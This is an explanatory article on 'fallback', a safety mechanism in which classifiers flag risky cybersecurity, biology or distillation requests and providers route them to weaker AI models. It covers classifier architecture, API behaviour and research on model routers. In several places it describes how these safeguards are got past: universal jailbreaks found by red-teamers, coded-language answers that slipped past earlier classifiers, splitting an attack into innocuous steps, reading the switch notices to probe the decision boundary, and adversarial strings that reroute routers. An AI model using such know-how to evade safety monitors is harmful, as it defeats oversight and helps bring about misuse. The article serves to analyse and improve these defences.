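# Routing flagged requests to less capable AI models as a safety mechanism

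## What fallback is and how it came into use

Fallback is a safety measure in which an AI provider has a less capable model answer requests that look like possible misuse, instead of the model the user chose. It is meant to keep a model's most dangerous abilities, chiefly in hacking and biology, away from the few people who would misuse them, while still giving everyone else some kind of answer. OpenAI began doing this with cybersecurity requests in February 2026. Anthropic has built fallback into its Claude Fable and Opus models since June of that year.

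In a typical case, a user of the Claude app asks Claude Fable 5 a question about virology. A separate AI system that checks every request flags the question, so Claude Opus 5, which is weaker in biology, answers instead. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

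Fable 5 is the stronger model and Opus 5 is the fallback, but the gap between them depends on the task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 comes within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on one coding benchmark, at half the cost per task. Opus 5 lags behind in long, autonomous biological research, which makes it suitable for answering flagged biology questions.

### Classifiers, errors and dual use

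A safety classifier flags the requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when someone asks Fable 5 for a safeguarded biology task or a harmful output.

A classifier can flag a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through. The share of harmful requests it lets through is its miss rate. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the coding model with which it introduced fallback, gives figures that bear on both errors. On a test set of hard cases, OpenAI's monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught, a miss rate of about 22%. Only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged deserved the flag. Neither figure applies to ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built the set from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that had beaten an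 earlier version of the monitor. The miss rate on everyday requests is probably lower. But harmful requests are also much rarer in everyday traffic, which by itself raises the share of flags that are false positives.

Providers can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier lets through and what it flags. Anthropic deliberately flags some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls the range they fall in the safety margin.

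Better classifiers would reduce the problem but not end it, because much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic points out that to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which can be worded identically whether it comes from someone who might patch the code or someone who might break in.

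The provider wants to limit uplift, meaning help towards serious harm beyond what a person could get elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. Answering a question provides little uplift if textbooks already contain the answer, however alarming the question sounds.

Some users will try jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of tasks. OpenAI had testers attack its monitor for 1,375 hours, and they found six universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI defined as those that produced prohibited content on all six sample prompts. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. The two campaigns tested different systems under different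 rules, so their results cannot be used to rank the companies.

### Other ways to treat a flagged request

Fallback is one choice among several, and from the user's side they look quite different.

| Response | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Fallback | An answer from a weaker model; in Claude, with a notice and the model's name |
| Refusal | No answer, sometimes with the reason |
| Pause for review | A halted task and a request to check the flagged action |
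| Suspension | Errors in place of answers until access returns |
| Hidden degradation | An ordinary-looking answer that is worse than it should be |
| Routing to a safer model | An answer from a different model, chosen for its handling of the subject |

Refusal was the default before fallback, and it still is for developers who build on Claude through its programming interface (the API). According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they receive a response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it, and must opt in if they want another model to try. Before fallback was automated, Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* advised developers who met frequent refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try Sonnet 4, which had different restrictions. In 2026, the provider began making the second attempt itself.

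OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the top of its internal risk scale. Before the release, the company warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the user may have to review the flagged action, while through the API the task stops. User review makes more sense as a defence against the model taking unauthorised actions, the other danger OpenAI had in mind, than against a malicious user. For misuse, OpenAI relies on other measures, such as training Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

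Suspension applies to the whole account, so it affects everything the owner does with the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily revoke an API customer's access to its cyber-capable models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. Further requests then return an error. If a company does not label its end users individually, one user's activity may cause all of them to lose access. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal before the seven-day period ends.

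Hidden degradation means secretly making the requested model less effective instead of switching to another model. Attackers get no sign that a safeguard has acted, but neither do honest users, who may then rely on a bad answer.

Routing to a safer model works much like fallback but has a different purpose. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those in which a user seems to be in acute distress, to models that reason longer before they reply. A provider does this to have the conversation handled with better judgement, whereas it uses fallback to have a less capable model respond.

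### From Codex to Claude

OpenAI first used fallback when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It announced in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that some requests with elevated cyber risk "may be automatically routed" to GPT-5.2, a more general and less cyber-capable model. This was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. On the same day, it opened a trusted access programme through which vetted users could get the full model for defensive work.

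In its announcement, OpenAI told users how to report a mistake but did not promise to notify them if their requests went to GPT-5.2. By April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) was advising Codex users to check whether they had been affected by running a small test command and reading the model's name in the output, which suggests that they could not count on being told.

Anthropic, by contrast, adopted fallback to widen access to a model it had been holding back. In April 2026 it had given Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to that smaller group. The two are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos 5. In Fable 5, it routed flagged cybersecurity requests, most biology and chemistry requests, and suspected attempts at distillation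 (the large-scale extraction of a model's abilities to train a competitor) to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to inform users each time, and in its early data more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

The arrangement ran into problems in its first month. On 11 June, Anthropic revised what its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 said about another safeguard, which covers requests about developing frontier language models. The help page now lists a narrow set of these requests among those that visibly fall back. Then a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

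By early August, Anthropic had released Opus 5, which took over Fable 5's flagged biology requests because Anthropic judged that it did not advance the frontier in risky abilities. In cybersecurity, however, Opus 5 has its own classifier and sends flagged requests, such as those to write exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system), to Opus 4.8. The same model can therefore be the fallback model for one subject and the stronger model for another. On 6 August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

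Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and falls back in the same way as Fable 5. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, and Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's. Opus 5.5 sends flagged biology requests and some requests about developing frontier models to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, rather than passing them to another model.

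The newest model in the line is Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. Flagged requests to Fable 5.2 probably fall back too, though Anthropic's help page on switching lists only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

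### Why Anthropic chose it

Anthropic has given two reasons for using fallback. At the launch, it said that a reply from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal" for users. The second reason is that a precise classifier takes a long time to build. Anthropic wrote that waiting until it had made much more progress would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and refined the classifier afterwards.

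The second reason depends on the first. A provider with an imprecise classifier has to set a wide decision boundary, which flags many harmless questions. If each of them ended in a refusal, Fable 5 would have been close to useless for a biology student. With fallback, the student gets an answer from Opus, so a wide boundary is more tolerable. This is a sound argument that fallback makes the system more useful, but fallback also brings a safety risk. It let Anthropic move up the release of a model that, by the company's own assessment, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. From the day of release, protection depended on the classifier, and the jailbreak in June showed the risk of relying on it.

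Neither reason implies that fallback is safer than refusal. Fallback appears less safe, because it passes a malicious user's request to another capable model instead of giving no help, though that model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Beyond those safeguards, Anthropic claims only that Opus 5 "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user" as Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published at the June launch, gave a stronger version, that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests at all.

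How much less help does the fallback model give, and for which kinds of attacker does the difference matter? An attacker can also learn from the notice that the model has switched that a request crossed the decision boundary. How much does that reveal? A patient attacker might never need to cross the boundary. In its system card, OpenAI listed among the remaining risks that someone could break a complex campaign into small, innocuous steps, and it marked that risk as under-studied. Does a second model make such splitting easier, and can a provider catch it by judging requests together over time? The classifiers also flag work by biologists and security researchers by mistake. What do these users lose when a weaker model answers, and what should a provider tell them when it switches models?

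## How a flagged request is detected and handed over

Anthropic has published more detail about its switch than OpenAI has, so its system is easier to follow from start to finish. Suppose a security engineer finds a crash in their company's software and asks Claude Fable 5 to write an exploit for it, to learn how serious the bug is. The purpose is legitimate, but Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier is designed to catch exploit writing, among other things.

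### A probe, then a classifier

While Fable 5 processes the request, it produces activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of its network to the next. A probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers instead of the text. In Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

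Anthropic modelled this design on an earlier system and has published figures for that system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the earlier system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5 probably uses different settings, since it covers more subjects and has a wider decision boundary.

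For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe uses activations from every layer of the model. When Cunningham and colleagues tried fewer layers, more attacks got through.

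Such a probe is hard to train because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every point in it. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, which is wrong in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by giving the most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

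If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the language-model classifier, which in this system is a retrained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The final score is a weighted sum:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The z values are raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. The probe has slightly more weight than the classifier, although it is much smaller. A strong score from either one can outweigh a mild score from the other. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second, smaller language model's scores did. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two language models together.

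In a month-long trial on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. Fallback on Fable 5 is probably much more common than the 0.05% flag rate, because the Sonnet system blocks only a narrow range of weapons-related requests.

Claude Opus 5 has the same kind of safeguard for cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a probe checks every request too, but flagged exchanges fall back less often than on Fable 5.

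### Why two stages cost less than one

Adding a screening stage saves money because the expensive full classifier then runs only rarely. If the screening stage costs s per exchange, the full classifier costs c, and the screening stage escalates a fraction e of exchanges, the average cost per exchange is s + e × c, compared with c for running the classifier on everything.

Cunningham and colleagues built two versions. In the earlier one, a language model about a third the size of the full classifier screened traffic and escalated roughly 10% of it. If the full classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this version uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Screening accounts for about 77% of that, so the obvious next step was a screen that needed less compute. The later version screens with a probe, which adds almost no compute because the main model has to calculate the activations anyway.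 With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues reported.

They also calculated how little computation probes need on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a classifier would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

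The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on all traffic, though part of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of these classifiers.

The two-stage design also reduces the harm from the probe's false positives. A suspicious score leads only to a closer look, which Anthropic compares to escalating the matter to a manager. The threshold can therefore be low enough to catch most attacks without annoying many users.

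Testing gave no sign that the lower-compute system is easier to break. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They had found two in 226,000 attempts against the single large classifier. Cunningham and colleagues present the new system as the most robust they tested, but counts of one and two are too small to show which of these designs is stronger.

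*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a similar result about cost with a somewhat different design, tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and a language model decides the cases in between. Together they made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can clear an exchange by itself but cannot block one without the classifier.

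The Google team also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until it redesigned them, and that even the improved probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to the defence. These weaknesses matter for Fable 5 because hacking with an AI agent tends to involve long sessions and persistent attackers. Anthropic weighted the training data for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers towards long agentic tasks, which it regards as the route to widespread abuse, and added attacks that its automated testers had generated.

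### What the classifiers check

Anthropic runs the classifiers on everything the model reads, including the engineer's latest message, files, web search results, Claude's memory of earlier conversations and material from connected services. If the engineer attaches somebody else's report on a piece of malware and asks for a summary, the report itself may cause a fallback.

The classifiers also check earlier messages in the conversation. The flagged request stays there after a fallback, so a user who switches back to Fable 5 may trigger the same classifier with an innocent follow-up. Anthropic suggests editing the flagged request before trying again.

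The published system also checks the model's answer as it is being written. Anthropic's previous classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers got past them by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these with a classifier that examines each answer together with its prompt. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities found by testers fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. The new classifier used 50% more computing power, which led the team to try a two-stage design.

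Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", but it doesn't name the signals. If they affect which requests are flagged, the same request could be flagged for one user but not for another.

### What happens in the apps and the API

In the Claude apps, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Claude for Microsoft 365, Opus 4.8 answers the engineer automatically, with the usual notice. According to Fable 5's system card, fallback is automatic in some other interfaces and users cannot turn it off, though the system records an event each time.

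By default, the API returns a refusal to the engineer's software. The response has status code 200, the web's code for success, and a `stop_reason` field set to "refusal". The `stop_details` field contains a short explanation and the category of the flag, which in this case would be "cyber". Anthropic also uses "bio", "frontier_llm" for work on competing AI models, "reasoning_extraction" for attempts to get at the model's internal reasoning, and "general_harms" for other parts of its usage policy. Some refusals have no category. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output.

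Anthropic has added to these categories since launch. Its developer guide from launch day, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), listed only cybersecurity, biology and reasoning extraction.

Because refusals return a success code, software that monitors only errors will miss them. Anthropic therefore advises developers to count refusals separately.

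To get an answer instead of a refusal, a developer adds a setting called `fallbacks` to the request. If the value is "default", Anthropic chooses a fallback model according to the category. The developer can also name up to three models from a list that Anthropic permits for the requested model, and the API tries them in order.

If the engineer's software had used this setting, the response would record the switch in three places. The `model` field would name Opus 4.8, which wrote the answer. The content would begin with a `fallback` block showing that the request moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 after a refusal in the "cyber" category. A list called `usage.iterations` would contain an entry for each attempt. In Anthropic's sample response, Fable 5 takes in 535 tokens and produces none, and then Opus 4.8 takes in 412 and produces 264.

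A developer can therefore tell which model answered, but the developer's customers may not be able to, because they see only what the developer's software shows them.

Only a safety classifier triggers the switch to another model. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error instead of an answer from Opus. If Fable 5 declines a request while Opus is overloaded, the API returns the refusal and the name of a model to try directly. If every model in the sequence declines, the developer receives the last refusal.

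The setting applies to a single request, not to an account or a session, so when an AI agent hands parts of a job to subagents, every subagent's requests need the setting. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the agent whose request is refused switches to the fallback model, while the others continue with Fable 5. Both models can therefore work on the same job at once.

Automatic fallback inside the API is still in beta, and it does not work for batch requests or for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's programming libraries can make the second attempt for non-batch requests, including those to Haiku 5.5, but developers have to arrange it themselves for batch requests.

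### When the flag arrives mid-answer

The checks continue while the model works, so a flag can arrive after the model has written part of the answer. Suppose Fable 5 has written three paragraphs explaining the engineer's crash and is starting on the exploit when the classifier flags the request. What happens to those paragraphs depends on whether the software uses streaming, in which the API sends text as the model produces it instead of sending the whole response at the end.

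With streaming, the engineer has already received the paragraphs, and the API cannot take them back. It inserts a `fallback` block to mark where Opus 4.8 takes over, and Opus continues from the text Fable 5 had written. Opus receives this visible text, but not Fable 5's internal reasoning or any instruction Fable 5 had begun writing to an outside tool.

Without streaming, the API discards the three paragraphs, so neither Opus 4.8 nor the engineer receives them. Opus 4.8 starts again from the engineer's request. Only `usage.iterations` records the discarded paragraphs, and they still count towards the bill.

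Dropping the text is safer because nothing the stronger model wrote in that answer is kept after the flag. With streaming, the weaker model can build on the text already sent. The classifier had not flagged the three paragraphs when they went out, which limits the danger, but a good explanation of a crash is a useful first step towards an exploit. The difference is small if flags come early, but in long tasks they often come late. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

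If a streamed response is flagged partway through and the developer has not set up fallback, the stream ends in a refusal. Anthropic tells developers to discard the incomplete text, which is sensible advice for honest developers but does not stop a malicious one from keeping the text.

A flag can also come before the first word of a streamed answer. The stream then identifies the model as Opus 4.8 from the start, and the engineer waits a little longer because the delay includes Fable 5's failed attempt. Bricken and colleagues report that in June the API did not mark this kind of switch within the stream. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the API puts a `fallback` block at the beginning, which makes the switch easier for software to detect.

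### Sticky routing

When the engineer asks a follow-up question in the same conversation, the API sends it straight to the model that answered last time, as long as the request includes the `fallbacks` setting. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. Without it, Fable 5 would probably decline again because the flagged request is still in the conversation, and the engineer would have to wait for another failed attempt and perhaps pay for it.

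To recognise the conversation, the API computes a hash of its opening part. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and any change gives a different one. Anthropic stores the hash and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages. It keeps this record for about an hour and applies it only within the customer's organisation. Developers cannot rely on the record completely, because the API may try the stronger model again at any time.

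Sticky routing is a way to save time and money, but it does little to restrain a suspicious user, because it applies only to one conversation and the same person can open a new one and start again with Fable 5. It can also affect an honest user who moves on to an unrelated question in the same conversation. Opus 4.8 may answer that too, without the question first going to Fable 5, which might have accepted it.

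These later answers are also harder to identify as fallbacks. They contain no `fallback` block, because no model declined the request. The `model` field still names Opus 4.8, and `usage.iterations` shows an attempt by the fallback model and none by Fable 5. A developer who counts only `fallback` blocks will underestimate how often the fallback model answers.

The apps get a similar result more simply by leaving Opus selected until the user changes the model. Anthropic's programming libraries keep their own record of which model accepted the conversation.

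### Which model takes over

Anthropic at first used Opus 4.8 as the only fallback model, but now chooses the fallback based on the stronger model and the subject of the request.

| Stronger model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Developing frontier AI models | Distillation, including extraction of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, from 11 June | Opus 4.8 |
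| Fable 5 and 5.1 since | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | Refused under the API's default setting |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Smaller models have classifiers too, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5.

The table follows from Anthropic's policy of matching safeguards to what each model can do in each subject. Opus 5 is weak enough to take flagged requests in biology but not in cybersecurity, so an Opus 5.5 user's flagged biology question goes to Opus 5, while a request for an exploit goes to the older Opus 4.8. The arrangement depends on Anthropic keeping older models in service. If it retired Opus 4.8, it would need another model that was weak enough at hacking but still good enough to be worth offering.

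Distillation is the exception to the general move towards fallback. Anthropic sent suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8 at launch, but it now recommends no fallback model in its API documentation for requests to extract reasoning, whichever model receives them. For Fable 5 and 5.1, its help page still lists distillation among the requests that fall back. Either the page is out of date or the apps and the API behave differently.

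Anthropic has not explained the change, but a plausible reason is that switching to a weaker model does little to stop a competitor from collecting material to train a model, since answers from Opus 4.8 are also worth collecting. The switch is more useful when someone wants help with a dangerous virus, because the weaker model is worse at biology. Blocking requests for Claude's full reasoning also hurts honest users less than blocking biology requests would, because a developer can ask for a short explanation instead, which the stronger model will usually provide.

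## What research on model routers shows

Developers were sending different requests to different models long before fallback, mainly to save money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the fees for commercial language models could differ by a factor of a hundred. Many requests are easy enough for a cheap model, so a developer who can identify them pays much less for almost the same answers. Researchers have since built, compared and attacked many systems that route requests this way. Their results help predict how fallback might fail, although a system for saving money differs from a safeguard in important ways.

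### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. A cascade starts with a cheap model, checks its answer, and moves on to a costlier model if the answer is not good enough.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that the best router for a fixed budget follows a simple rule. It estimates the quality q of each model's answer and the cost c of getting it, then picks the model with the highest value of

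q − λ × c

The weight λ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. With two models, the request goes to the costlier one when

q(strong) − q(weak) > λ × (c(strong) − c(weak))

Suppose the weak model costs $1 per thousand requests and the strong one $6. The operator is willing to pay an extra dollar for every three percentage points of accuracy, so λ is 0.03 and the right-hand side is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. On a hard legal question, the weak model has a 70% chance of being right and the strong model 90%. The gain of 0.20 is more than 0.15, so the strong model answers. On a simple translation, the chances are 95% and 98%. The gain of 0.03 is less than 0.15, so the weak model answers. If the operator's budget shrinks and λ rises to 0.05, the right-hand side becomes 0.25 and both requests go to the weak model.

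A cascade with the same two models costs $1 per thousand requests for the first attempts, plus $6 per thousand escalated requests, so it saves money only if it escalates fewer than five in six. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of cascades, because small models often fail on complex tasks and every failure requires a full run of the larger model.

A cascade has better evidence than a router because it can examine an actual answer, whereas a router has to predict quality from the request alone. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, a cascade is worth using only if seeing the answer considerably improves the estimate of quality. Otherwise, it is better to pick the right model at the start.

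FrugalGPT was an early cascade for commercial models. A small trained model scores each answer, and the cascade stops once a score passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues reported that it could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes a smaller saving in one of FrugalGPT's own detailed case studies, where matching GPT-4 cut the cost by 80%.

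*RouteLLM* (2024) introduced four routers that choose between a strong and a weak model. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025), the routers were trained on about 80,000 comparisons of two models' answers from the website Chatbot Arena, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. Each router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and sends the request to that model if the estimate passes a threshold. One router is built on BERT, a small language model, and another on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. A third compares the request with similar past ones. The fourth uses matrix factorisation, which represents requests and models as lists of numbers and calculates how well they match. The code and trained weights are public, so researchers who attack routers often start with these four.

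Dekoninck and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a system that can start with any model and move to any other. How much it helped depended on how well it could estimate quality. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, they assumed the system could check each fix against the correct tests. Their methods beat the older ones by up to 14% on this test, while ordinary routing did no better than a simple mix of models. On a set of maths and coding problems where the type of problem showed which specialist model to use, routing scored 58.2, compared with 47.0 for a conventional cascade. Without a good estimate of quality, the combined system gained at most 1.2%.

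### How well routers work

Routers have performed worse in recent benchmarks than in the papers that introduced them. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 13 leading models, including GPT-5. The best routers raised accuracy by up to 4% over the best single model, or matched that model at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others did worse than the best single model. FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate than the best single model, though the comparison is not quite fair because it chose from a different set of models.

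Li and colleagues also tested routers on 20 small models of similar size, where the aim was accuracy alone. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Perfect router | 91.6 |

A hypothetical perfect router would always pick a model that has the right answer, if there is one. The best real router achieved only about a sixth of the improvement that a perfect router would achieve over the best single model. Much of the shortfall came from questions that few models could answer. When at most three of the 20 models were right, two of the leading routers picked a correct one less than a quarter of the time.

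*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found the same pattern across 21 routing methods and five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. One of the simplest methods, which looks up similar past requests and uses the model that did best on them, came second on average. Training on ten times as much data, with larger text encoders and more fine-tuning, added only 1.24 points. Lu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that routers mostly learn which models are good in general rather than which one will succeed on a particular request. A router may need to see part of an answer to do better.

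*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same group at Rice University, tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions. Most relied too heavily on their strongest model, although two cut costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% of their accuracy. GPT-5, which has a built-in router, was the most accurate but came seventh overall because it could choose only among OpenAI's models and cost much more. When the team reworded the questions or added typing errors, several routers, including commercial ones, often chose a different model.

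Kassem and colleagues found another weakness when they gave routers simple coding, maths and translation tasks that a weak model could do as well as a strong one. RouteLLM's matrix factorisation router sent at least 99.8% of them to GPT-4o, the strong model. It had apparently learned to classify maths and coding questions as hard, largely regardless of how difficult each one was.

### What changes when the aim is safety

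A cost router sends hard requests to a stronger model, while fallback sends dangerous ones to a weaker model. Anthropic's fallback system can redirect a request before the stronger model writes anything, as a router does. It can also interrupt an answer and hand over to another model, as a cascade does, except that a cascade starts with the weaker model.

The routing rule needs different quantities too. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, H the extra harm if the stronger model answers a malicious request instead of the fallback model, and L the loss to an honest user who gets the weaker answer. Switching models reduces the expected damage when

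p × H > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (H + L). If the extra harm is 999 times the honest user's loss, the threshold is one in 1,000. The provider should then switch models for any kind of request that is malicious more often than that, even though nearly all the people affected are honest. This is the logic behind Anthropic's safety margin. Cost routers don't face such a lopsided choice, since their mistakes lead to a worse answer or a slightly larger bill.

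The rule also implies that the best fallback model is nearly as capable as the stronger model in most subjects but much weaker in the dangerous one. If the fallback could help an attacker almost as much as the stronger model, H would be close to zero and switching would achieve little. L would be large if the fallback were poor at everything.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a safety system because some errors do much more harm than others. When a router designed to cut costs misjudges 5% of requests, each mistake wastes a little money or slightly lowers the quality of the answer. But a safety classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests may be much less protective than that rate suggests, because an attacker can keep trying until a request gets through and then reuse what worked.

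A safety system is also harder to evaluate than a cost router. Researchers can score a router against questions with known answers, but a provider seldom learns whether a request that looked harmless contributed to an attack months later. The finding that good estimates matter more than the choice between routing and cascading therefore applies especially to safety, where the system must estimate the intention of someone who may be hiding it. Most users of a cost router have no reason to deceive it, though some would like to get the expensive model at the cheaper model's price.

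Safety classifiers probably share some weaknesses of cost routers. A safety classifier that judges mainly by subject will flag a student's virology homework and may miss a dangerous request that seems to be about something else. Safety classifiers may also be sensitive to wording, as cost routers are, because both learn to classify text from examples. Anthropic saw its classifier improve when it began judging Claude's answers together with the prompts, which fits the suggestion that routers should see part of an answer.

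The cost savings do not carry over. Fallback can cost more than using the stronger model alone, because some flagged requests involve two attempts.

Kassem and colleagues gave several routers 50 harmful prompts. RouteLLM's matrix factorisation router sent 4% of them to GPT-4o, and its BERT router sent 8%. The rest went to Mistral 7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to all of the prompts, with or without a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused every plain request and every prompt using one type of jailbreak, but a more persuasive type succeeded 60% of the time. Amazon's commercial router for Anthropic's models sent 10% of the harmful prompts to the stronger model, while its router for Meta's models sent 69%. These results need careful interpretation before they are treated as evidence against fallback.

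Fallback deliberately sends harmful requests to the weaker model. Doing this made things worse in the experiment because Mistral 7B had weaker safeguards as well as weaker abilities. A fallback model has to be less capable in the dangerous subject without being easier to jailbreak. The cheap models in cost routers may not meet this requirement, because nobody chose them for safety.

### Attacks on routers

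In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues studied whether users could trick a router into giving them the stronger model. They used an automated search to find short, mostly meaningless strings of text that could be added to any request to make it look more complex. They tested these strings on RouteLLM's four routers, set to send about half of all requests to the stronger model.

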